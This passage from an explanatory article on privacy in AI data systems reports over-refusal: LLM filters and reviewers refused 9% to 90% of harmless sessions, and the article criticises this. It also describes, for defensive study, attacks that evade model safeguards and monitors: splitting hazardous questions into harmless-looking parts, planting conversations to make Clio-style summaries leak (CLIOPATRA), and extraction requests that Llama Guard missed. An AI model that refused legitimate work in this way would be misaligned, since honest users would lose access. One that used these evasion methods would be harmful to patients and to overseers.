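GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models are probably much better at working out what two totals imply. But the model in this test has no access to the patients' data, including how many are over 70, so it can't determine whether the nurse's two questions isolate anybody. One advantage is that its refusals can't reveal a diagnosis, whereas an auditor's can. But its decisions about which combinations are dangerous are guesses, since the same two questions could be harmless in a large hospital.

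**False alarms.** When attacks are rare, even a good classifier mostly stops honest users. GPT-4o refused 9.3% of the harmless test sessions, and the trained model refused 15.7%. If a hospital handled 10,000 sessions and ten were attacks, at these rates GPT-4o would catch about seven attacks and turn away about 930 honest users. The trained model would catch eight or nine and turn away about 1,570. Real false-alarm rates may be lower, because some of the harmless test sessions are altered attacks that still look suspicious.

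A separate reviewing model was worse. It refused between 73% and 90% of the harmless sessions, depending on the model, even though it received the correct SQL for every question, which no real system has.

**Unfamiliar tests.** The same process generated the ShieldSQL sessions and the training data, which favours the trained model. On SecureSQL, an older collection built from existing sets of database questions, the trained model was 64.4% accurate and GPT-4o was 60.2% accurate. The trained model caught 45% of the direct requests in SecureSQL, compared with nearly all of those in ShieldSQL.

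Most models became less accurate as the number of questions in a session grew, although the trained model held up better. The sessions averaged only 1.95 questions, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would handle an attacker who spreads a few useful questions among a hundred others. Scores on attention redirection, which inserts irrelevant questions between the useful ones, suggest that spreading them out would help the attacker considerably.

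**Comparison with noise.** *SAFENLIDB* also compares its trained model with differential privacy, which adds random noise to the answers. It assumes that noise prevents almost every leak, but gives the noise method no credit for correct answers because a noisy number almost never matches the exact one. On a combined score for safety and correct answers, where higher is better, the trained model got −13.8 on ShieldSQL and noise got −15.8. On SecureSQL, noise did better, with −16.4 against the model's −24.4.

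This scoring is too harsh on noise, because it counts an answer of 3,001 as wrong when the true total is 3,000. The same study found that noise shifted answers by about 1 on average at one setting and by about 10 at a setting ten times as strict. Either error would be acceptable for a hospital with 3,000 diabetic patients, but even the smaller one would make the totals of an eight-patient clinic almost useless.

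### Why checking each answer is not enough

Glukhov and colleagues measure how much an attacker learns from the change in the attacker's beliefs. If the attacker thinks a secret is true with probability *b* before seeing the answers and *a* afterwards, the leak is

*a* × log₂(*a* ÷ *b*)

Suppose an attacker thinks that each of the eight patients has a 25% chance of having diabetes, independently of the others. The table shows what the attacker learns about Hugo.

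| What the attacker sees | Chance that Hugo has diabetes | Leak in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 0 |
| Only the total for all eight patients: 3 | 37.5% | 0.22 |
| Only the total for the other seven: 2 | 25% | 0 |
| Both totals | 100% | 2 |

A filter that allowed up to 0.25 bits of leakage per answer would let both totals through, even though together they leak 2 bits. Most of that leak comes from combining the two totals, which a check on each answer alone can't measure. Clio's auditor failed for a similar reason. It checked each cluster description without data showing that one person had written nearly all the conversations behind it.

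Glukhov and colleagues prove that a limit on how much each answer leaks can still be useful if it is strong enough. The total leak is then at most the number of answers times the limit, plus a term for how much the answers depend on one another. But the limit must hold for everything the attacker might already know. An attacker who knows that two of the other seven patients have diabetes can work out Hugo's diagnosis from the clinic's exact total alone. An exact total therefore can't meet a low limit, so the system would have to blur or withhold it. That would also hurt honest users, such as the manager, who wants the same total.

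The researchers also tested the idea on models with filters, using 744 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security that the filters flagged as unsafe. A small attacking model split each question into smaller, harmless-looking ones, sent them to a larger model and combined the replies. This extracted more information than a standard attack that uses prompts to bypass the larger model's safeguards, and it triggered the filters less often. The test targeted dangerous knowledge rather than patient records, but the method is the same as in attacker-led reconstruction.

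### What filters are still good for

A filter can be useful even if it can't guarantee anything. Glukhov and colleagues argue at the end of their 2023 paper that operators should treat this as a computer security problem, where access controls and user monitoring reduce risks that nobody can eliminate.

MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* describes a result by Masahiro Kaneko and Tim Baldwin, researchers at the university, on how many questions an attacker needs. If each reply leaks *I* bits about the secret, an attacker who wants an error rate of at most *e* needs at least log₂(1 ÷ *e*) ÷ *I* questions. For an error rate of 1%, the minimum is 7 questions if each reply leaks one bit and 665 if a filter reduces the leak to a hundredth of a bit. A limit of 200 questions would then stop an attack that the filter alone could only slow down. But nobody has a reliable way to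 measure how much a paraphrased letter leaks.

Filters also usually stop the people most likely to try, such as someone who tells a chatbot to print its documents or asks an agent directly for Hugo's diagnosis. An attacker who gets around the filters with ordinary questions obtains paraphrases, which make a much poorer copy of the archive. Filters are therefore most useful against careless users and large-scale copying. They do almost nothing to stop the nurse, who needs two questions that no sensible filter would refuse.

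### Monitoring the whole session

Tests on single messages are misleading. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* recorded 311 first leaks, and only 19 came in the opening turn, so a test that stopped there would have missed 94% of them. Most of the leaks came soon afterwards, so a monitor also has to react quickly.

A monitor that reads the whole session can still miss an extraction attack if it checks for the wrong thing. In a test by He and colleagues, Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, received the full history of SECRET's questions and the chatbot's replies and flagged nothing. Llama Guard checks for content that is harmful in itself, and SECRET's messages read like ordinary work instructions.

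Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *NEXUS*, built a monitor that keeps a running record instead. An agent must submit a plan before it acts, listing the tools it will use, the data they touch and the permissions they need. NEXUS checks the plan against nine fixed rules, scans it for sensitive tables and suspicious addresses, and calculates a risk score. It then allows the plan, blocks it, asks the user to confirm it or sends it back for changes. The record for each session covers which people or items the agent has exposed, which permissions it has accumulated and how often it has attempted something unsafe.

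In a test of sessions where each step looked safe alone, NEXUS caught none of 95 unsafe turns without the record. With it, NEXUS caught all 95 and raised no false alarms on 25 harmless cases. But the researchers wrote these sessions themselves and have not tested the system on real ones. Having no false alarms in 25 cases is also consistent with a true rate as high as 13%, which would be far too high for a busy hospital.

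The monitor is fast, typically taking about a fifth of a millisecond per plan. Its main weakness is that it judges what the agent does, so it can't separate two users who want the same actions for different reasons, such as the nurse and the manager, who both ask for totals from the same table. On AgentHarm, a test that pairs harmful tasks with harmless ones that often use the same tools, NEXUS scored only 0.59 out of 1.

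To catch the nurse, the monitor would have to record which patients each total covers and work out which diagnoses the totals determine, as an auditor does. Even then, it could track only the answers its own system gives. It can't account for what a colleague has passed on, or for Grace already knowing her own diagnosis.

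## How does differential privacy limit what many answers reveal?

The clinic can't know what Grace knows about her own health or what a receptionist has told the nurse. Differential privacy works regardless of what the attacker knows, because it changes the answers instead of screening the questions. The system adds random noise to each total so that the result would look much the same with or without any one patient's data. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the idea in 2006, three years after Dinur and Nissim proved that a database can't answer many questions accurately without exposing its records.

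### The definition

Let D be the clinic's database, D′ the same database with one record added or removed, and M the program that answers questions, including its random noise. Sadia, Chen and Roy Chowdhury (2026), in *PIMENTO*, give the standard definition. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of databases and every set O of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

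If δ is zero, no output can be more than e^ε times as likely with Hugo's record as without it, or the other way round. Seeing the output can therefore change an attacker's odds that Hugo is in the data by at most that factor. If the attacker starts at even odds, their probability that he is in the data can rise to at most e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε).

| ε | Highest possible share of correct guesses | Most members an attacker can detect while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members |
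|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.996% |

At ε = 1, the definition allows the attacker to get a hint, and at ε = 10 it allows near certainty. These are upper limits, and the attacker may learn less, depending on how the program adds its noise.

The same limit applies to a diagnosis when the system releases a count of cases, because changing one diagnosis moves the count by only one. An attacker who thought Hugo had a 25% chance of diabetes could be at most 47.5% sure after one answer at ε = 1.

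The δ in the formula allows for rare failures. A program that publishes the whole table with probability δ and otherwise outputs nothing would satisfy the definition, so δ has to be far below one divided by the number of patients. Sadia and colleagues set δ to one in a million for each answer.

### Noise on the clinic's totals

The Laplace mechanism is the usual way to meet the definition for a total. The operator first works out the sensitivity, which is the most that one record can change the answer. For a count of diabetes cases, it is 1. The program then adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve that peaks at zero and falls by a factor of e with each step away from it. The size of that step, called the scale, is the sensitivity divided by ε.

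With ε = 1, the noise has a scale of 1. If the true count is three, the program might publish 4.1. It could also publish 4.1 if the true count were two, but that would be less likely by at most a factor of e, the limit in the definition, because the two noise curves are centered one apart.

Now the nurse asks how many patients have diabetes and how many aged 70 or under have it. The true totals are three and two. The noise in each published total has a standard deviation of 1.41, so the noise in the difference between them has a standard deviation of 2. The true difference is 1 if Hugo has diabetes and 0 if he doesn't, so the standard deviation is twice that gap. If the nurse guesses that Hugo has diabetes whenever the published difference is above 0.5, the guess will be right 62% of the time.

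Grace does slightly better. She knows that she doesn't have diabetes, so the total for X3 is Hugo's diagnosis plus noise, and her best guess is right 70% of the time. That is still below the 73% ceiling, which the clinic can guarantee without knowing anything about her.

The noise doesn't depend on the size of the group. The clinic can answer "How many patients over 70 have diabetes?" even though Hugo is the only patient over 70, and the answer reveals no more than any other total. At ε = 1, the error is at most 3 in 95% of answers, whether the true total is 3 or 3,000.

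Lahjouji and Colaco report that most systems in production fix a privacy budget in advance and return the most accurate answer it permits. A hospital's analyst could instead state how accurate an answer must be, and the system would use the smallest ε that achieves it. If the hospital can accept an error of up to 30 in 95% of answers, each total can be released with ε = 0.1 instead of 1.

### Why the losses add up

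Suppose the nurse asks each question 100 times, and the system adds fresh noise every time. Averaging 100 answers divides the standard deviation by 10, so the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of 0.2. The nurse's guess about Hugo's diagnosis is now right more than 99% of the time.

Each answer obeyed the limit for ε = 1, but the factors multiply. Two answers can shift the odds by a factor of e × e, the same as one answer at ε = 2. By this rule, called composition, the nurse's 200 answers total ε = 200 for patients aged 70 or under, whom both questions cover. Only one of the questions covers Hugo, so his total is 100. Neither total offers any protection.

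Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, measured this in a different setting, where a user's agent adds noise to the user's medical values before sending them to outside services. When a service requested the same value 16 times and the agent added fresh noise each time, the service's reconstruction error fell from 21.8% to 6.2%.

Adding up the privacy loss from each answer gives a safe but pessimistic total, because the worst case rarely happens on every answer. Allowing a small δ makes tighter formulas possible. For 200 answers at ε = 0.1, simple addition gives a total of 20, while a standard tighter formula gives less than 10 if δ is one in a million. This total still grows without limit as the questions continue.

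The operator therefore sets a privacy budget, a cap on the total ε. Once users' questions reach the cap, the system has to refuse new ones or reuse old answers. Repeating an answer that has already been released reveals nothing new, so it doesn't add to the total. In the test by Anshumaan and colleagues, a system that added noise once and stored the result revealed no more after 16 requests than after one.

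Reusing stored answers only when a question has the same wording is not enough, though. The nurse could ask for the number of cases under 55 and the number at 55 or over, add the two, and then do the same with splits at 50 and 60. Each split gives a new estimate of the same total, and the nurse can average those instead.

To prevent this, the hospital can publish one noisy table and calculate every later answer from it. Suppose the table has 100 cells, one for each combination of age band and postcode. Each patient is counted in only one cell, so the total privacy loss is at most ε = 1, however many questions people ask. However, this method reduces accuracy. The hospital-wide total adds up the noise in all 100 cells, so its standard deviation is 14 instead of 1.4.

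### One row or one person

The definition protects one record, but a person may have many. Suppose the clinic also keeps a table with one row per visit, and Hugo has come in 12 times about his diabetes. Adding noise of scale 1 to the count of diabetes visits protects any single visit at ε = 1. But removing all of Hugo's visits changes the count by 12, so somebody who knows the other patients' visits could tell with 99.9% accuracy whether he is a diabetic patient.

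To protect people instead of rows, the system needs a column that identifies each person and a cap on how much each person can contribute. If each patient counts for at most five visits, noise of scale 5 protects everyone at ε = 1. The total is then less accurate, because it leaves out seven of Hugo's visits and carries more noise. Google Cloud says in its documentation for the BigQuery database that choosing the wrong column, such as one that identifies transactions instead of people, could expose sensitive data. It also says that when the software sets the caps automatically, small data sets can be badly undercounted or return no result.

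Snowflake, a company that sells cloud databases, similarly advises that row-level protection is enough only if each person appears in a single row. Its software can protect only one kind of entity per table, so a hospital would have to choose between protecting the patients and protecting the doctors in a table of appointments.

Questions that link several tables make this harder, because one row can affect many rows of the result. Sadia and colleagues give the example of counting the patients to whom cardiologists have prescribed a certain drug. One query links prescriptions directly to staff, and a single cardiologist may have written hundreds of them. Another links medication orders to visits, each of which may have only a few orders. Both queries give the correct answer, but removing one row could change the first query's result by hundreds, so it would require far more noise.

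If the program scaled the noise directly to the largest number of linked rows, users could infer from a sudden increase in noise that somebody with many linked rows had joined. Sadia and colleagues instead use a bound that changes only gradually from one database to a neighbouring one, so the amount of noise doesn't reveal anyone's presence.

Related people are a further problem that no choice of column solves. Suppose a household of four always catches the same infections. Each person changes the count of cases by one, but an attacker who wants to know whether the household was ill can look for a change of four. With noise of scale 1, the attacker is right 93% of the time, compared with 70% when the target is unrelated to anyone else in the data. Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn from adding Hugo's own record, but not what they can infer about him from other people's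 records.

### Questions asked in ordinary language

A data agent can use differential privacy only if the database adds the noise before the agent sees the result. An agent told to blur its answers still has the exact figures in its context. Snowflake blocks queries that return individual rows from a protected table and gives only noisy totals and averages.

The budget must also track each query the agent runs, even when the user makes only one request. At ε = 1 per count, the eight counts behind the manager's single request about diabetes and age would use a total ε of 8. Snowflake's *Adjust privacy controls* explains that each total or average in a query uses some of the budget, so asking for both in one query uses twice as much. An agent that explores the data before answering could use up a week's allowance on one question.

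The agent also needs to know that the numbers are noisy. Snowflake's documentation says analysts can't tell that a table is protected unless they query the noise interval, and advises the data owner to tell them. A language model that receives 4.1 might report "about four patients have diabetes" as fact. It might also treat a negative count as an error and run the query again, which uses more of the privacy budget.

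An English question usually has several correct translations into SQL, and ordinary software isn't designed to choose the one that needs the least noise. Sadia and colleagues built PIMENTO to address this problem. In their benchmark of 886 questions with more than one correct translation, the noise required by alternative translations differed by a median factor of 10.5.

PIMENTO starts by making an artificial copy of the database under differential privacy, with a one-time privacy loss of ε = 1.6. A language model then builds candidate queries table by table and runs them on the copy. The search adds no privacy loss because it uses only the copy. It favours queries whose answers agree with those of many other candidates, a sign that they are correct, and penalises queries for each table that raises the noise. Finally, PIMENTO runs the chosen query on the real data and adds the noise, with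 a further privacy loss of ε = 1.0.

The table shows how often each method found a query that was both correct and the least noisy one available.

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Told to prefer low noise | PIMENTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| XiYanSQL 32B | 49.1% | 37.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.7% | 30.1% | 74.6% |
| Phi-4 | 42.1% | 28.6% | 71.2% |

Two of the three models did worse when told to prefer low noise. That isn't surprising, because the best translation depends on how many rows link to each other in the actual data, which the question's wording doesn't reveal. On average, PIMENTO's answers had 4.1 to 9.6 times less noise than those of the two simpler methods.

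Its queries were correct for 80% to 83% of the questions. A wrong query doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, because PIMENTO fits the noise to whatever query it runs, but the user gets a noisy answer to a different question and may not notice. The differentially private part of the system also handles only counts, not averages or sums.

The ε values for 20 questions add up to 21.6, which on its own would allow an attacker to be nearly certain. The paper's definition protects one row of a table, so a patient with 12 visits, each in its own row, has less protection than the stated ε suggests.

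PIMENTO can also add less noise for users who are already allowed to see some of the records. If a researcher has full access to the records of patients in a study, the noise only has to hide the other patients' records. When Sadia and colleagues gave users access to 90% of the records, the average noise fell by between 11% and 56%, depending on the database. They assigned this access artificially because the real privacy policies in their tests didn't produce such cases. But if a user passes the less noisy answer to someone without the same access, that person learns more than the ordinary guarantee would allow.

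### What commercial databases offer

Several database vendors offer a minimum group size, differential privacy or both. Google Cloud's *Restrict data access using analysis rules* describes an "aggregation threshold" in BigQuery that drops any group with too few people from the results. A minimum group size doesn't stop a differencing attack, which Snowflake's documentation describes as a weakness of simple totals.

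For differential privacy, the vendors publish the settings they allow or suggest:

| Product | Privacy settings | Budget reset |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflake | Default limit of 233, with 0.5 for each total or average | Weekly by default; can be daily, monthly, yearly or never |
| Google BigQuery | The owner sets a budget and a maximum per query, anywhere from 0.001 to 10¹⁵ | None among the listed settings |
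| AWS Clean Rooms | ε from 1 to 20, with enough noise per query to hide 10 to 100 people | Monthly if the owner chooses |

Snowflake's figures come from *CREATE PRIVACY POLICY*, and the range for Amazon's cloud business, AWS, comes from *DifferentialPrivacyTemplateParametersOutput*. These figures don't show what customers choose. Google's example sets ε at 10 per query with a budget of 25.6, so the third query fails. Google says it used such high values only because the sample table is small. An ε of 10¹⁵ would meet the definition of differential privacy but give no practical protection, because the noise would be far too small to notice.

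Snowflake's default limit of 233 is loose. Even by simple addition, it allows 466 totals at 0.5 each. Snowflake says that about 1,000 totals at 1 each fit within the limit, so it must count losses by a tighter method than addition. If each answer at 0.5 had Laplace noise of scale 2 and every repeat drew new noise, an employee could ask 466 times how many patients over 70 have diabetes, average the answers and get Hugo's diagnosis right more than 99.9% of the time, all in the first week.

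The company defends using looser settings than academics recommend by arguing that researchers assume attackers have unlimited computing power and access to every other data set, and that real analysts don't want to lose access by attacking the data. The attack on Hugo needs only a short script, so the first argument doesn't apply to him. The second is more convincing, because 466 identical questions would stand out in a log, but it depends on someone reading the log.

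### Resets

A reset sets the running total back to zero, but people still know what they have already learned. Snowflake's *Working with privacy budgets* justifies resets by noting that new rows keep arriving and analysts haven't yet learned anything about them. This reasoning holds for a table of this week's sales, where old rows drop out, but not for the clinic's table, where Hugo's diagnosis stays. With weekly resets, the default limit of 233 allows a total of more than 12,000 in a year.

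AWS's *create_privacy_budget_template* advises against monthly resets for rows that people query repeatedly, because the resets allow "arbitrary amounts of information to be revealed" about those rows. The clinic should therefore set a lifetime budget for each patient's data, or accept that the guarantee covers only one period at a time. Under a lifetime budget, the manager's monthly report must eventually stop or get much noisier. If a lifetime total of ε = 1 had to cover ten years of monthly reports, each report could use about 0.008 by simple addition, and its noise would have a standard deviation of about 170.

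The budget also has to cover everyone who might share answers. Snowflake tracks privacy loss separately for each customer account, so two companies that pool their results can learn twice as much as either limit allows. Within one account, an owner can give a group of users a single budget, but one user could then exhaust it and lock out the others. AWS applies a single budget to all the protected tables in a collaboration, because the same person may appear in several of them.

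### Where software falls short of the mathematics

In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) to help buyers judge products that claim differential privacy. NIST gives the example of a vendor that promises its software will make re-identification impossible. No positive ε can justify that promise, since even ε = 1 lets an attacker guess correctly up to 73% of the time. The guidelines arrange the factors a buyer should check in a "differential privacy pyramid" and list common hazards in implementing the mathematics in software.

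The vendors' documentation describes several such hazards. Google warns that a user could learn about the data from how long a query takes, or write a query that fails only when a certain record is present. The noise would not prevent either leak, because it isn't added to running times or error messages. Rounding in computer arithmetic can also weaken the noise on numbers with decimals, though Google says its whole-number noise doesn't have this flaw.

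Snowflake treats the number of rows in a protected table as public and returns it exactly, without using any of the budget. For the clinic's table of all patients, this reveals only how many patients there are. But if a diabetes programme keeps its members in a separate table, the exact row count can expose a new member the same way the clinic's two monthly reports exposed Hugo.

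## Can differential privacy protect answers and summaries written in prose?

The clinic can protect a count by adding random noise to it, but it can't add a number to a sentence. Researchers have therefore looked for steps where a chatbot or an insights system counts or chooses something, and added noise at those steps.

### Why a sentence is harder than a count

One patient can change a count of diabetes cases by at most one. A language model writes a sentence token by token, choosing each one from a vocabulary of up to about 50,000. Tang and Wang (2026) point out in *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that an answer of only ten tokens has up to 50,000¹⁰ possible versions. Each token also reveals a little more about the same letters, so the privacy losses add up along the sentence as they do over a series of totals.

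One letter can also change the whole sentence a chatbot writes. If the search fetches Hugo's letter, the chatbot may write that a 76-year-old man started insulin in May, but without the letter it would write something else. Differential privacy requires each sentence to be almost as likely with the letter as without it, so the chatbot can give a useful answer only when many letters support it. A system that reliably tells a nurse Hugo's insulin dose can't be differentially private for Hugo. It needs to protect his dose by checking that the nurse has permission to read his letter.

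### Letting the letters vote

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 letters and a nurse asks what treatment patients with a diabetic foot ulcer usually get first. *Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy* (Koga, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which the software fetches the relevant letters, splits them at random into groups and gives each group to a separate copy of the model. Each copy votes for the next word of the answer. Hugo's letter is in only one group, so it can change only one vote. The software then draws a word at random, with odds that favour the words with the most votes.

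*Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) picks the word by a random draw weighted by votes. Each vote multiplies a word's weight by e^(ε÷2), or about 1.65 at ε = 1. Suppose 31 of 40 copies propose "pressure", as in pressure relief. Its weight is about 5.4 million, and the 50,000 words without votes have a weight of 1 each, so the software picks "pressure" 99% of the time. With only 15 votes, its weight would be about 1,800, and the software would pick an unrelated word more than 96% of the time. A drug that only Hugo's letter mentions gets one vote, so it has almost no chance of being picked.

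Koga and colleagues improve the odds of choosing a suitable word by first narrowing the vocabulary to a short list, which uses some of the privacy budget. Using budget for every word still exhausts it quickly. When asked what type of literature *The Great Gatsby* is, their basic system wrote "The Great Gatsby is a" and ran out of budget before it reached "novel".

Their better version checks whether the votes agree with the word the model would write without any documents. The check is noisy and uses up budget only when it finds that they disagree. In the nurse's answer, "patients with a diabetic foot ulcer usually" uses almost no budget, while "pressure" uses more. This version mostly needs ε = 10 or more per answer to beat the same model without an archive.

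Tang and Wang instead have the model write one answer per letter and count how many answers contain each word. If the tenth most common word is ahead of the eleventh by more than two answers, no single letter can change the top ten, so the software can release those ten words as they are. The software has to add noise to the test of that gap, because the result could also reveal something about the letters. The model then writes the final answer using only the question and the released words, or answers from general knowledge if the test fails.

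This method starts to help at about ε = 2 per answer. But Tang and Wang tested it on trivia questions, and most of the correct answers were one to four tokens long. A few keywords would capture much less of the content of a paragraph of wound-care advice.

### A budget for each letter

In both methods, every new answer adds to the total privacy loss. Wu and colleagues avoid this by giving each letter its own budget. Their system, MURAG, deducts from that budget only when the letter's relevance to a question passes a fixed threshold, and it stops using the letter once the budget runs out. The total loss for Hugo's letter then depends on how often the letter passes the threshold, and it never exceeds the letter's budget, however many questions people ask.

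In the main tests, MURAG could use each letter to answer only one question. It answered 100 questions with a total ε of 10 and in most cases did better than the same models without an archive. Applying the voting method separately to each question needed a total ε of more than 1,000 to do as well.

The system would retire every letter that passed the threshold for the nurse's question about foot ulcers, including any that the model didn't use. If a colleague then asked how long foot ulcers take to heal, the best letters for answering would no longer be available. In *From One Query to Many*, Zhang (2026) calculates how fast this happens. If a letter passes the threshold for one question in a hundred, there is an even chance that the system has retired it after about 70 questions. If it passes for one question in four, the chance is even after fewer than three.

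The trivia questions in the tests suited MURAG because most documents were relevant to only one or two of them. On a set of related questions, only 17.6% of the documents it retrieved were among the 50 most relevant. A variant, MURAG-ADA, raised the share to 40.7% by using part of the privacy budget to set a threshold for each question. Allowing each document to be used for five questions also helped, but it multiplied the total ε by five.

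The system can draw on its earlier answers without further privacy loss, so it can still answer repeated questions. But a hostile user could force it to retire most of the diabetes letters by asking a few broad questions about diabetes, much as they could exhaust a shared query limit.

### A synthetic archive

A hospital can also use its privacy budget once, before anyone asks a question. *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Mori, Kakizaki and colleagues, 2025) presents DP-SynRAG, which writes an artificial archive and lets the chatbot search only that.

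The software has a model pick keywords from each letter and adds noise to the count of each keyword. Each of the most common keywords, such as "ulcer", defines a group of letters, and a letter can join only a limited number of groups. After letters that don't fit their group are dropped, a model rewrites each group as one new text. To choose each word, the software adds up the scores the model gives to possible words based on each letter in the group, caps the influence of any one letter and draws the word at random. The nurse's question would then retrieve an invented letter about foot ulcers that reflects what many real ones have in common.

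Mori and colleagues tested this on patients' questions about 100 fictitious diseases, which no model could know from its training. They compared it with a method by Nicolas Grislain that adds randomness to each answer. The table shows how often the answer named the right disease.

| System | ε | Phi-4-mini | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No archive | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary RAG | No limit | 87.0% | 85.2% | 86.2% |
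| Private answers | 10 per answer, about 10,000 for the 1,000 questions | 59.9% | 67.1% | 48.9% |
| Synthetic archive | 10 in total | 67.3% | 67.1% | 61.3% |

The synthetic archive did at least as well as private answers in eight of nine comparisons across three sets of questions, with a far smaller total ε. When the private answers had to share a total ε of 20, they failed completely by the twentieth question.

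Both methods did badly on rare diseases. With Phi-4-mini, accuracy depended on how many letters mentioned the disease:

| Letters naming the disease | Private answers | Synthetic archive |
|---|---|---|
| 30 or fewer | 0% | 0.7% |
| 30–60 | 13.7% | 25.8% |
| 60–90 | 41.8% | 64.2% |
| 90–120 | 62.6% | 72.4% |
| 120–150 | 81.2% | 75.9% |
| More than 150 | 75.1% | 79.1% |

Mori and colleagues argue that unreliable answers about rare diseases are unavoidable, since a system that answered reliably about a disease with three patients would reveal that those patients exist. They are right, so the method suits questions about common conditions in a large hospital but would be almost useless to an eight-patient clinic.

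The artificial archive also goes out of date, and each time the software rereads the real letters to refresh it, the letters still there lose more privacy. By simple addition, twelve full refreshes a year at ε = 10 would total ε = 120, though Mori and colleagues note that the software can refresh only the groups that changed.

### What a quoted ε leaves out

All these systems report results near ε = 10, but the number means something different in each. Zhang, who co-wrote two of the five systems in the survey, argues that an ε value is meaningful only if readers also know whose data it protects, how many answers it covers and what the system shows its users.

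The voting method's ε of 10 covers only one answer, so simple addition gives a bound of 1,000 after 100 answers. The best possible formula lowers that by less than a thousandth, though at ε = 1 per answer it would lower the bound from 100 to about 83.5. MURAG's ε of 10 covers any number of questions because it retires letters. DP-SynRAG's does too, as long as the chatbot never consults the real letters.

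All five systems guarantee privacy for each document, so the guarantee is weaker for a person with several. If Hugo has twenty letters in the archive and each has a guarantee of ε = 10, the bound for Hugo is ε = 200. The allowance for rare failures, δ, grows even faster. With the voting method's settings, the general formula for multiple documents gives a δ of 2.2 for a patient with only two letters, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. The hospital could merge each patient's letters into one document, but the search would then fetch whole medical histories instead of the relevant page.

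**Sources.** Many chatbots list the documents behind an answer so that users can check it. Such a chatbot always shows Hugo's letter if the search fetches it, but can never show it if the letter isn't in the archive. No value of ε allows a probability to change from 0 to 1, because e^ε times zero is still zero, so δ would have to be 1. Showing sources at random doesn't help, because the system could show any real letter with a probability of at most δ. The guarantee therefore fails once the chatbot links to the real letters, however carefully it words its answers.

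Similarity scores cause a milder version of this problem. Some search services return a score with each match, so an insurer with a copy of Hugo's letter could submit the text as a question, and a top score of 1.00 would almost confirm that the archive holds it. *ScoreShield* (Razeghi and Rahimi, 2026) adds random noise to the scores and then moves any impossible value, such as 1.3, back into the range from −1 to 1.

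This takes a lot of noise, because replacing one letter could change its score by as much as 2. With δ at one in a million, their formula gives a standard deviation of about 11 at ε = 1 and about 1.1 at ε = 10. Even the smaller one is more than half the width of the scale, so a single noisy score is a poor guide to how well a letter matches. The method also protects only one release of scores, not repeated questions, and it doesn't protect the text of the answer. A hospital that doesn't need to show scores should hide them.

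Mori and colleagues also set δ at one in a thousand, but for an archive of 10,000 letters δ should be far below one in 10,000.

### Urania

Summaries of many conversations are easier to protect, because they are supposed to describe what people have in common. *Urania*, by Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google (2025), presents a differentially private counterpart to Clio.

Suppose Hugo has asked a chatbot why he wakes up shaky since starting insulin.

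1. **Clustering.** As in Clio, software turns each conversation into an embedding. A noisy clustering algorithm then releases only the centres of the clusters, and each conversation joins the nearest one.
2. **Size.** The software adds noise to the number of conversations in each cluster and skips clusters that look too small.
3. **Keywords.** A model reads a sample of conversations from the cluster and picks up to five words for each from a fixed list of about 200. Hugo's might be "diabetes" and "insulin". The software counts the words, adds noise and keeps the most common.
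4. **Summary.** Another model writes the description from those keywords alone.

The model that writes the summary never sees a conversation or a description of one, so it can't repeat that a 76-year-old man wakes up shaky. An attacker who plants instructions in a conversation can only change which five keywords the software counts for that conversation. Hugo's protection also doesn't depend on the other 49 people in his cluster being genuine, as it did with Clio.

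Liu and colleagues compared the results with those of a simplified copy of Clio on a public collection of chatbot conversations. The totals below include 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for building the keyword list.

| ε for clustering | ε for keyword counts | Total ε | Share of topics captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No noise | No limit | 90.7% |
| 10 | 5 | 17 | 72.3% |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 46.1% |
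| 4 | 2 | 8 | 27.1% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 7.8% |

Most of the damage seems to come from the clustering. As the noise increased, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300, and some centres were so far from any real conversation that none were assigned to them. Liu and colleagues couldn't tell which topics disappeared, but small ones are the most likely to have been lost.

Urania looked better on other measures. A language model comparing pairs of summaries chose Urania's 62% to 70% of the time. But when it graded the summaries separately from 1 to 5, both systems averaged below 1.4, so it was choosing between two poor summaries. Lowering the total ε from 17 to 5 also barely changed how close in meaning Urania's summaries were to the nearest ordinary summary. That measure is calculated only for the summaries that survive, so it doesn't account for missing topics.

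### CLIOPATRA against Urania

Annamalai and colleagues also tried CLIOPATRA, the attack that pads a target's cluster with planted conversations, on a worst-case version of Urania whose keywords were the list of possible diseases. The table shows how many of the attacker's answers were right.

| Models | Urania, ε = 25 | Urania, ε = 50 | Clio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 | 15% | 71% | 100% |
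| Llama 3 | 35% | 58% | 100% |
| Claude | 48% | 65% | 100% |

The attack fails more often against Urania because the noise can put a disease nobody mentioned in the summary. Suppose Hugo's conversation is the only one in the cluster that names a disease, so his disease has a count of 1 and the other 46 on the list have 0. If each conversation can add only one disease, ε = 1 means noise of scale 1. Hugo's disease then has the highest noisy count about 6% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. At ε = 5, it does so about 78% of the time.

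Urania hides more than this at the same total ε because it divides ε between its steps and allows up to five keywords per conversation, which requires five times as much noise on each count. An attacker can therefore still be unsure at a total ε of 25.

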